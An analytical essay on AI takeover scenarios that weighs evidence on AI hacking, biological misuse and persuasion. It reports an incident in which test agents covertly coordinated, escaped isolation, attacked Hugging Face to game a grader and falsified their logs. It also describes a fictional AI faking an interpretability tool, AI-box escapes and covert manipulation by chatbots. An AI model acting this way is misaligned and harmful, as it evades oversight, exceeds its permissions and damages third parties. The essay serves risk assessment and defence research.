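Hacking is one of the first dangerous skills that AI acquires in AI 2027. OpenBrain trains Agent-1 to write code and browse the web so that it can help with research, and the same training makes it a good hacker. By February 2027, US officials are more interested in Agent-2's value for cyberwarfare than in anything else it can do. But finding flaws in software is different from carrying out a whole attack. To take over, an AI would also have to seize critical systems and keep them while their owners fight back, which is much harder.

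### What the scenarios assume

*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to AI 2027, measures hacking ability by a "hacking horizon", the length of task at which an AI succeeds half the time. Task length is the time a top team of five people would need. The supplement also estimates the chance that OpenBrain's best model would succeed if it tried to take over the computers it runs on.

| | December 2026 | August 2027 | December 2027 |
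|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking horizon | 5 hours | 400 hours | 200,000 hours |
| Controls some computers without people knowing, or until they shut them down | 1% | 30% | 80% |
| Controls a whole cluster, including the off switch | under 1% | 10% | 50% |
| Copies itself out of the data centre | under 1% | 4% | 30% |

At 2,000 hours a year, 200,000 hours is a century of work for the team. Dean gets this figure by assuming that hacking improves in step with AI research, which by then runs a thousand times faster than it would without AI. The high odds of a takeover therefore depend on an intelligence explosion happening first.

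Stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI, requires no such leap. At a security workshop in November 2024, 21 of 27 participants agreed that a state would probably steal an American company's best model before 2030. In AI 2027, China steals a model with the help of an insider and years of spying. AI also helps the defence in that scenario, since a copy of Agent-1 that monitors network traffic detects the transfer, though too late. Dean thinks research secrets are even harder to protect than weights, because a month's most important ideas fit into about ten kilobytes and a thousand employees may know them.

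Dean doesn't expect attackers to stay ahead for good, and tentatively predicts that both countries will approach a "defense favoured limit" through 2028.

In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander expects hacking to alarm people before biological weapons do, because AI is improving especially quickly at coding, hackers need no laboratory supplies, and there are more hackers than would-be terrorists. He thinks this order would be better, because governments would have to work out how to regulate dangerous AI before it could help anyone make a disease.

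### Finding flaws

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release widely. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reported that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, a system known for its security. In a test on flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview produced a working attack 181 times, while Anthropic's previous best model had done so twice in several hundred attempts. Engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview for an attack in the evening and had one by morning.

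Anthropic had not trained Mythos Preview specifically for this. The ability came from general improvements in coding and reasoning, much as it does for Agent-1 in AI 2027. An independent tracker of the story's predictions counts Mythos Preview as about a year early because it resembles Agent-2, but by the story's own dates it is closer to nine months early.

Some of the flaws are in cryptography software, which keeps messages and payments secure. Anthropic gave about 50 organisations early access to Mythos Preview, and its update on the programme, *Project Glasswing* (2026), describes a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use. Mythos Preview built an attack that would let someone forge a website's certificate and run a convincing copy of a bank's site. The library's developers have since fixed the flaw.

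A patch was enough because the mistake was in one program. A weakness in the underlying mathematics would be worse, since every program that used the broken method would be vulnerable, and spies could read encrypted messages they had stored years earlier. But even a mathematical breakthrough can leave a particular system safe. For example, when *n* is 1,024, an attack that takes 2ⁿ steps needs 2¹⁰²⁴ steps. A breakthrough that reduced this to *n*^(log₂ *n*) steps would still leave 2¹⁰⁰, which is too many to be practical.

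### Running whole attacks

To attack an organisation, a hacker must combine many steps across several computers. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network in which a full takeover takes 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the takeover, succeeding in three of ten attempts. According to AISI, a later version succeeded in six of ten, and also completed a simulated attack on industrial equipment in three of ten. A five-hour task for Dean's team of five is 25 hours of work, so on this one test the later version had roughly the ability Dean expected by December 2026.

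AISI's networks were small and had no active defenders. The model started with access to them and was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI therefore draws no conclusion about well-defended systems.

Hackers have also used AI against real organisations. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic described how a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude against about thirty targets. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work, while people chose the targets and approved the important steps. The group broke into only a few of the targets, and Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work.

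In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data, without anyone telling them to. OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of difficult hacking exercises, and had tried to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other. Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to communicate and sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

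The agents were trying to cheat on the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some may have no known solution. Most of the agents had already worked out how to produce the right answers illegitimately, but they believed the grading program would check their methods. They attacked Hugging Face to look for clues about how to fool it. OpenAI's grader made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores. Wijk and colleagues found that agents realised the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group.

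The agents found exposed login details on 10 July and had administrator-level access to several of Hugging Face's clusters by 12 July. They then turned back to OpenAI's network and gained full control of a research cluster. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had detected an autonomous attack (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #78*). OpenAI's monitoring didn't raise an alarm until 19 July, and OpenAI connected the two events a day later.

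This is strong evidence that AI can carry out a complex attack on a real company, but the attackers had unusual advantages because OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test and supplied the computing power. The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and looked mainly at one week of activity. OpenAI could redact their report, though they say they noted every important redaction. In September, AISI found that OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra still made unauthorised attacks on shared software in simulations, and did so more often than earlier OpenAI models.

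### Whether repairs can keep up

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws before attackers do. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it found with an earlier model two Firefox versions before. Anthropic reports that it and its partners found over ten thousand serious flaws in the first weeks of the programme. Epoch AI found that major software organisations publicly reported more than 3.5 times as many serious flaws in June 2026 as in any month before the announcement, though part of the rise may be because more people were looking for them.

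Fixing the flaws takes longer. Anthropic keeps a public count of the flaws it has reported to open-source projects, whose code anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. Openwall (2026) recorded that by 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of patches for 97. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 and knew of patches for 629. The share with a known patch doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without one tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by 22 May, about 60% of the flaws reported by then would still have had no known patch more than five months later.

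These figures overstate the danger somewhat, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it or decide that it isn't worth fixing, and Anthropic sent many reports without an independent check. But some maintainers were so overloaded that they asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies can fix their own code faster. In three weeks, they used another Claude model to patch more than 2,100 flaws.

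The delay matters because attackers will get similar tools. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that models anyone can download are four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI cautions that this doesn't predict how soon downloadable models will match Mythos Preview. But if the lag is similar, many of the flaws reported in May will still be unfixed when they do.

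A patch protects only those who install it. Browsers usually update themselves within days, but a hospital scanner or factory controller can run for decades on software that nobody maintains. Attackers can also study a published patch to find the flaw it fixes. Mythos Preview can turn known flaws into working attacks, so a hospital that is slow to update may be in more danger after the fix comes out.

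Carlini and colleagues expect attackers to benefit in the short term if companies release such models carelessly, and defenders to benefit in the long term, once they can remove flaws before releasing new code. They cite automated testing tools as a precedent. People once feared these tools would help attackers, but the tools now protect much of the world's open-source software.

Formal verification could go further, because it proves mathematically that a program has some property instead of testing it on examples. The obstacle has been the amount of work required, with the proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, taking 20 person-years. Most of the flaws that Carlini and colleagues describe are memory errors, so if AI made it easy to prove that a program has none, defenders could permanently block an important class of attack.

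But a proof covers only the property someone chose to prove. It wouldn't have stopped the agents from using the Hugging Face login details that people had left exposed online.

### Seizing and keeping control

An intruder who takes over a power company's network has to keep control of it despite people who can change passwords, restore backups, replace equipment or switch the machines off. Christiano's route to a takeover and the Sable story depend on AI keeping control in the face of such resistance. AI 2027 depends on this less, because officials willingly give Agent-5 most of its power.

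The Hugging Face incident is some evidence that AI could do this. OpenAI shut down the agents' first message board in early July when it rebuilt the system they were using, but within days they made another and regained internet access. They then operated for eleven days before OpenAI's alarm. In that time they arguably used some computers without people knowing, which Dean gave a 1% chance for the end of 2026. Some agents also falsified parts of their own records. Wijk and colleagues found this in about 7% of the transcripts they checked, though it was on a small scale and meant to fool the grader rather than people.

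However, the agents did not hold Hugging Face against determined resistance. The attack faded by 12 July because many agents, including its main coordinators, had reached the end of their runs, and the others had found little of use. After the alarm, OpenAI began stopping the remaining runs and later locked away the model mainly responsible. An AI that had planned to survive might have behaved differently, but it would have needed somewhere to run. Dean expected the best models to take up about eight terabytes by the end of 2026, so a copy would need powerful servers whose owners might notice it.

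The claim that AI could seize and keep control of critical systems has little direct support so far. Researchers could test it by building a realistic copy of a power company's network, staffing it with professional defenders, and giving an AI a month to take control and keep it. They would record how long the AI kept control after the defenders noticed it, and how often it got back in after they removed it. AISI already plans simulations with active monitoring and defenders who respond in real time.

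The quality of the defenders' AI should vary too, since Buterin and AI 2027 disagree about how good it would be. If the attacker kept control only when the defenders' AI was a year out of date, the danger would come mainly from one company getting far ahead. If the attacker kept control even against equally capable AI, spreading defensive AI widely would not be enough.

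## Whether AI makes biological attacks more likely

In takeoff stories, either a person uses AI to help cause an outbreak, a danger that outside testers expose in AI 2027, or an AI uses a disease to kill off humanity, as Consensus-1 does in the race ending. Misuse could happen without a takeoff, since it needs only a capable chatbot and someone who wants to do harm, while a takeover by disease needs an AI with its own aims and the means to carry on without people.

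Sceptics of misuse doubt that AI knows enough, or that it can make up for a lack of practical skill, while sceptics of the takeover stories doubt that any disease could kill everyone. Misuse and takeover therefore need different evidence. A trial finding that chatbots help students in a laboratory would give little reason to think extinction more likely, and proof that some people would survive any plague wouldn't show that terrorists are less dangerous.

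### What AI knows

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, an early RAND study (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), concluded that the AI models of the time did not measurably change the risk of such attacks. Teams planned biological attacks on paper, some using only the internet and others also using one of two AI models. According to the trade site AI CERTs, there were four scenarios, and teams of three spent up to 80 hours on a plan. Judges scored the plans on a nine-point scale, and those made with AI scored 0.22 points lower on average.

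Walsh (2024) warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* against treating RAND's result as conclusive, partly because the study was small. It had 15 teams, an average of five for each of the three conditions. If one team in a group of five had scored two points higher, the group's average would have risen by 0.4 points, nearly twice the difference RAND measured.

By 2025, AI was outscoring specialists on written tests. The Virology Capabilities Test, written and reviewed by virologists, asks about practical problems in laboratory work. OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialties, according to a post on METR's site (2026). The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a version of the test with 279 questions, 172 of which require images. This version leaves out explicitly hazardous material, so it measures relevant knowledge, not the ability to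 carry out an attack.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top forecasters. The median expert gave a 0.3% chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. That estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on the virology test. Sustained for ten years, those annual rates would give a 3% and a 14% chance of at least one such epidemic. Most of the experts thought AI would not reach that level on the test until after 2030, but o3 had reached it by April 2025.

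Taken literally, their answers imply that the risk is already 1.5% a year. But later in 2025, after AI had passed the test, the institute questioned a different group of 77 people, and their median estimate was again 0.3%. The comparison is rough, because the groups differed and the later survey also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. Still, it suggests that people found the test result less alarming once AI had achieved it. They may have learned that the test was a poor guide to danger, or they may just have got used to the result. Either way, it is now hard to argue that AI knows too little biology to help an attacker.

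### From written answers to laboratory work

An AI model's high score on written questions does not necessarily mean it can help a novice succeed in the lab. An expert has already spotted the problem in each question and described it in the right terms. A novice working in the lab has to notice that something is wrong, describe it well enough to get a useful answer, judge whether the answer makes sense, and then carry it out by hand.

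Two trials from February 2026 show how large this gap can be. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports a trial in which novices worked on biology problems at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts with only the internet had also tried four of the problem sets, and novices with AI beat them on three. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the novices were not getting the most out of them.

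*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the other trial, which took place in a real laboratory. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete five tasks that stand in for the work of producing a virus. Half could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with the safety filters switched off, and half had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

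AI did seem to help with parts of the work. 69% of people with AI succeeded at keeping cells alive, compared with 55% of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also split the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, more people completed the step with AI than without. But both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because it's easier to copy a hand movement than to follow a description of one.

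The result surprised most of the 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists whose forecasts Parry, Williams and colleagues describe in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Their median forecast was that 12% would succeed without AI and 27% with it. The virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%. After seeing the results, 65 of the forecasters again estimated the risk of a major outbreak in 2028. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. These risk estimates include accidents, such as laboratory leaks, as well as attacks.

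### What the laboratory trial could detect

So few people finished the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Its designers had assumed success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. If AI had tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17%, the chance would have been 73%.

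Pooling the results from all the tasks gives a more sensitive estimate. It suggests that AI makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For these models and novices, a doubling is therefore still plausible, but an effect as large as the one in the computer trial looks unlikely.

The trial was also easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, did each task separately and didn't have to obtain any materials. But they worked only four hours a day and could not study at home, and 40% of those with AI never showed it a picture of their work. The METR post, by a co-author of the trial, stresses that the trial covers only novices. Trained biologists might gain more from AI because they can recognise a wrong answer, but they are harder to study because there are fewer to recruit and there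 is no agreed measure of success for new research.

The models' age may matter most. Four new leading models came out while the trial was running, and many more have come out since. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) presents a reanalysis of one of the core tasks by RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. Notebooks and chats showed that, of the 56 people with AI who had apparently chosen the right materials, only 29 had been following a plan that could have worked. Twelve people succeeded, which is 41% of those 29 but only 21% of all 56. The lower figure had made lack of practical skill look like the main obstacle.

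The AI had often given wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), also from SecureBio, argues that nobody should rely on inexperience to keep people from causing harm. The doubt about practical skill is still better supported than the doubt about knowledge, because most people failed even with a workable plan. But it rests mainly on a trial of models that are now more than a year old.

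Repeating the trial with current models would show how much has changed. The forecasters expected 7% of novices with AI to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in 2030. If 25% of novices with AI and 5% without it succeeded in a repeat, the forecasters' median estimate of the risk of a major outbreak would rise to 0.7%. The first trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year to set up and run. Its co-author proposes running such a trial about every six months, so that companies can check what their faster written tests mean in practice.

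### What the companies are finding and blocking

The trial's participants used models without safety filters, so it measured more help than an ordinary customer should be able to get. In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have contributed to a biological weapon. Gounder (2026) points out in *Anthropic report* that the company blocked them although no law required it to. Five cases can't show how common such attempts are, but the users were scientists, the group that the laboratory trial left out.

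Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, add that people don't always know how an AI system will behave, which makes it hard to design limits for it. OpenAI's newer tests go beyond written questions. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes one in which the model predicts the results of 21 unpublished experiments. Another measures how much of a simulated laboratory procedure the model can carry out on its own, using harmless organisms. If AI could run laboratory equipment without help, a user's lack of manual skill would no longer offer much protection.

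The experts in the 2025 survey thought two kinds of safeguard could remove most of the added danger: keeping the best models closed with protections that are hard to bypass, and requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make a flu virus, the median estimate of the yearly risk was 1.25%, compared with a baseline of 0.3%. With both kinds of safeguard in place, the estimate fell to 0.4%, which removes about 90% of the increase.

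Safeguards on closed models protect people only while downloadable models are much less capable, because users can strip the safeguards from a model they download. Screening DNA orders works whichever AI the customer used, so it would still help if downloadable models caught up.

### Whether a disease could kill everyone

A takeover by disease, as in the race ending, is a far larger undertaking. Killing everyone would mean killing 80,000 times as many people as an epidemic with 100,000 deaths. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that both superforecasters and experts in a 2022 forecasting tournament rated biological threats less likely than AI or nuclear war to cause extinction. These categories can overlap, because an AI could use a disease.

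In 2025, three RAND researchers studied whether AI could cause human extinction. Their starting hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too numerous, adaptable and widely spread. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, explains in Scientific American that they asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. They concluded that even all the world's nuclear weapons would probably leave survivors, but that an engineered pandemic was a plausible extinction threat.

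They thought the main obstacle would be reaching everyone, more than making a disease deadly enough. Communities would isolate themselves once they saw what was happening, and a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. The RAND team listed four things an AI would need:

- the aim of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough
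- the ability to keep going without people, since it would have to hunt for survivors after society collapsed

They concluded that the attempt would fail without all four. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build an AI with all of them, perhaps by accident, but opposes stopping AI development because people would lose its benefits.

By the time Consensus-1 attacks in AI 2027, it arguably has all four, since it controls the robots and the governments and finds people in its way. RAND's analysis is therefore compatible with the scenario's race ending. But it implies that this ending is only as likely as the events that put the AI in this position, and most of those have nothing to do with biology.

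An AI could also take power without killing everyone. The Netherlands surrendered to Germany in May 1940 after five days of fighting, having lost fewer than one person in a thousand. In the Sable story, the disease at first makes the survivors more dependent on AI, and extinction comes later. So doubt that a plague could reach every island is a good reason to question sudden extinction, but a much weaker reason to question a takeover.

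In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2025) replies to Buterin's argument about defences and accepts part of the criticism of the race ending. He says the real event would probably be messier than the scenario, which the team had to keep short and simple, and might look more like a war. He also agrees that careful preparation could defeat any particular attack, including a biological one. But a far more capable AI might find a strategy that nobody had prepared for, or sabotage the preparations. If so, the limits of today's methods would not limit what such an AI could do.

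This is a fair warning against treating RAND's three threats as a complete list. It is nearly impossible to test, because evidence that known methods fail doesn't count against an unknown one. It also applies only to AI far beyond human ability, so it gives no reason to think an earlier, weaker system could overcome the obstacles RAND found.

The possibility of sabotage is easier to investigate. In the same discussion, the researcher Tom Davidson suggested that a company ask its AI for the 50 most promising defence projects and ask human experts for their own list. If the AI missed an excellent idea that the experts had found, the company would have some reason to suspect it. Kokotajlo doubted that this would work, because employees would disagree about whether a strange list showed bad intentions or just a different opinion. He conceded that it would be different if the whole company already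 distrusted its AI. A company could try this comparison with its current models to find out how often the two lists differ when nobody suspects sabotage.

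## How far AI can persuade people

RAND's researchers thought that an AI could not wipe out humanity without first persuading people to help it. Most takeover stories include some persuasion, but they vary greatly in how much they assume. In the most extreme, an AI on an isolated computer talks its guard into releasing it in a single conversation. In *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, a company head gradually gains political power through AI-run persuasion; an earlier draft had a military coup instead.

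In AI 2027, Agent-5 has an easier task. The committee that oversees it decided months ago that things were probably fine, nothing bad has happened since, and China is close behind. Agent-5 also supplies much of the committee's evidence. It builds a fake tool for reading AI models' thoughts, which passes every test but falsely reports that Agent-5's thoughts are harmless. Senior officials then talk to Agent-5 for hours a day because its advice is so good, and those who refuse fall behind rivals who use it. Kokotajlo and colleagues are unsure whether even a superintelligence could talk a typical person into betraying their country, but Agent-5 doesn't need to do that in their scenario.

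### The AI-box games

Yudkowsky ran a famous test of the claim about the guard in 2002. He was arguing with people who thought a superhuman AI would be safe if it could only exchange text with one person, and who were certain they would never release it. He offered to play the AI in a private chat while they played the guard, or "gatekeeper". The gatekeeper had to keep talking for at least two hours but could refuse to release the AI for any reason or none. Yudkowsky could not offer real bribes or win by a verbal trick, and he would pay the gatekeeper $10 in the first game and $20 in the second for holding out. Both gatekeepers, Nathan Russell in March and David McFadzean in July, let the AI out.

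People then began offering thousands of dollars to play. According to a passage quoted in the encyclopedia article *AI-box experiment*, Yudkowsky played three more games, won the first, lost the next two and stopped because he disliked "the person I turned into when I started to lose". In *AI Box Experiment Update #3*, another player, Tuxedage, describes winning a game, then playing the two highest bidders to find out whether the win had been luck, and losing both games.

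Three wins in five games are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The gatekeepers were also unusual people. Yudkowsky chose the early ones because they advocated boxing AI and couldn't imagine being persuaded, and the later ones were curious people with money to spend. The rules forbid both players to reveal anything except the outcome, so nobody can check whether the winning arguments would work on anyone else, let alone on someone guarding a real AI. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". They do show that even a human can persuade some people who feel sure they would refuse.

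### What controlled experiments have found

Better evidence began to appear in 2024. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand recruited 2,190 Americans who each believed a conspiracy theory. Among those who discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo for three rounds, belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later. The AI was arguing for the truth, which might have made persuasion easier, but Costello and others reported in 2026 that AI can also talk people into conspiracy theories.

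Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and co-authors (2025) studied debates involving 900 people. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) reports that GPT-4 had a success rate of 64.4% when it had personal information about its opponent. That corresponds to odds about 81% higher than those of a human debater without such information. Because both the debater and the information differ in this comparison, it doesn't show how much the information added.

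A much larger project suggests that personal information added little. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models for about nine minutes. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after. The persuasive conversations moved their ratings by an average of 9.4 points compared with those of people who had no such conversation. Personal information added less than one point, regardless of how the researchers used it.

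Two methods worked better. The first was telling a model to offer facts and evidence, which raised its effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. Each extra checkable claim in a conversation was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. The second was training for persuasion, in which the researchers trained a separate model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind, then used it to choose the best of at least 12 candidate replies at every turn. This raised the effect of freely downloadable models by 2.3 points and made one small enough to run on a laptop about as persuasive as a leading commercial model.

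Larger models were also more persuasive, but only by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in computing power. If that trend continued, a thousandfold increase would add less than five points. This only weakly supports the idea that persuasion will become irresistible as models grow, although a trend among existing models can't rule out methods that only a superintelligence would find.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), from the same research group, compares AI with skilled people. It analyses 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether their partner was human. The table gives effects in points on the same kind of scale.

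| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, averaged eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. After the AI had beaten them, 43 of them practised against it and studied what it would have written in their place, but they still finished 4.1 points behind it.

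The AI's advantage came largely from volume. It replied almost instantly with about 294 words, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human message length and speed, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Under those limits, the models argued about as well as a champion debater, which is impressive but far short of persuasion that nobody can resist.

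### The cost in accuracy

Methods that made models more persuasive often made them less accurate. In the 2025 experiments, 62% of the claims by one version of GPT-4o were accurate when it was told to use information, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, roughly twice the average.

When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to make up information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive, so false claims do not seem to be what persuades people. Perhaps models make them because they have to produce so many claims that they run out of well-supported ones. Listeners' suspicions offer little protection, because in the 2026 experiments the share of false claims barely correlated with whether people felt their partner had lied (0.05).

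### Whether the effects last

In the 2025 study, about 40% of GPT-4o's effect on political opinions remained after a month. Much less remained in the longer 2026 follow-up, in which Hackenburg and colleagues questioned people again five to ten months after their conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

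An AI in daily use could repeat its message many times, and one experiment has tested this. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, the chatbot began quietly arguing against some participants' views on a universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Eight weeks of this moved their opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely people's answers vary). A single openly persuasive conversation moved another group by 0.36, about ten times as much. If the policy had been on a ballot, the hidden campaign would have shifted the vote by about one percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

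One reason is that opportunities were rare. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more of them, 40% of the targeted users never saw basic income mentioned. But the estimated effect on those who did receive the arguments was only 0.068, perhaps because a passing remark is much weaker than a sustained discussion. Users also rated the altered chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues point out that they deliberately kept their instructions restrained and did not train the model to persuade, so a determined company might persuade users more effectively, though with a greater risk of discovery.

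### From changed opinions to a takeover

A shift of 13 points on a 100-point scale is large for political campaigning, but it doesn't mean that the AI can control what a person does. Someone who moves from 40 to 53 on a tax policy has changed their mind a little, without giving anything up, and will probably have mostly changed it back by next year.

Some studies have measured actions rather than opinions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* that a conversation of about seven minutes made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition in one experiment and 19.7 points more likely in another. In the study with canvassers, AI increased donations to Save the Children by 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, compared with 7 pence for the professionals. But these acts take little effort or money, and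 the effect on petitions was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. The setups that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, so a high score on an opinion test is poor evidence that an AI could get an engineer to hand over a password. In none of these experiments was anyone asked to do something illegal or disloyal.

People who take the takeover stories seriously can reply that an AI might need to persuade only a few people in the right positions, not the average person. How much this helps the AI depends on the institution. Suppose an AI has a 30% chance of persuading each of ten people, independently. If any one of them can give it access, it succeeds 97% of the time. If it needs six votes out of ten, it succeeds about 5% of the time. But the chances would not be independent if all ten relied on the same AI for advice, and a committee that already leans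 the AI's way needs much less persuading.

The few people in charge might also deliberately use the AI to persuade others. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* warns that senior officials could gain exclusive access to superhuman persuasion and strategy and use them to increase their own power. In that case, the AI wouldn't need to persuade the officials themselves.

AI might also become more persuasive through long relationships. The human and AI persuaders in the 2026 experiments were talking to strangers, and a friend or a trusted doctor may have far more influence. The eight-week experiment found no clear sign that the effect grew over time, but most users received only a handful of relevant messages, so it hardly tests what happens when someone confides in an AI every day for a year.

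An AI seems most likely to gain influence over leaders through their ordinary dependence on its good advice, which the persuasion studies cover least. A minister who has followed an AI's recommendations fifty times with good results may follow the fifty-first without hearing any argument for it. RAND's *AI as Strategist* suggests that leaders may be too arrogant, and too unsure of the outcome, ever to hand over strategic decisions completely, and contrasts this with taking guidance from AI. But Agent-5 only needs to give guidance at first, because an adviser can have great influence by choosing which options to mention, without changing the minister's opinion on anything.

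### Whether personal assistants can filter manipulation

Yann LeCun thinks AI will also protect people from manipulation. As Koçak and colleagues summarise his argument, an AI trying to persuade someone will have to get past that person's own AI assistant, which will be at least as smart and will block manipulation the way a spam filter blocks junk mail. Buterin argues in *My response to AI 2027* that the assistant could be somewhat weaker than the attacker, as long as it runs on the user's own device and is loyal to the user. He suggests that protecting politicians, civil servants and programmers would be enough at first, since a few people make the most important decisions.

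*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) describes a small test of whether a second AI can protect people from a manipulative one. In the study, 120 people made decisions with an AI's help, such as which job candidate to hire or how much of their computer a coding agent could read. In some conversations the AI had a hidden goal. For half the participants, a weaker AI, the "warden", read the conversation and sent them private warnings. People did what the manipulator wanted 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% with one, though some might have chosen the same thing anyway. In simulations where AI models played the human part, a weak warden cut manipulation from 34.7% to 13.5%, and one as capable as the manipulator cut it to 10.8%. A warden may therefore not need to be as capable as the manipulator, at least when the gap is no wider than the one between today's models.

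The warden also raised false alarms, which made people 8.6 percentage points less likely to make the right choice when the AI was honest. If falling for manipulation and rejecting good advice do equal harm, the warden is worth using only when at least one in five conversations is manipulative. If manipulation does 20 times as much harm, the threshold falls to about one in 80. For most people, who mainly ask a chatbot for recipes and help with emails, today's warden would probably do more harm than good. A general taking advice from an AI that may be untrustworthy has much better reason to use one.

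LeCun's comparison with spam also assumes that the persuader and the filter are different systems. In the eight-week experiment, the user's own assistant did the persuading. In AI 2027, officials' favourite assistant is Agent-5, and the older models meant to monitor it are far less capable or are on its side. A filter would help there only if somebody else had an independent AI that was nearly as capable. LeCun's argument, like Buterin's about physical defences, therefore depends on how far ahead the leading AI is.

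Even a loyal AI assistant that filters what its user reads might miss the most effective persuasion. The assistant can check facts, but Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate claims persuade about as well as inaccurate ones, so another AI could select only true statements that support one side. Outside auditors might catch this more easily than an assistant that follows a single conversation. Velez and colleagues note that hidden persuasion has to appear in a chatbot's answers, and that auditors could ask it the same questions repeatedly and check whether the answers change.

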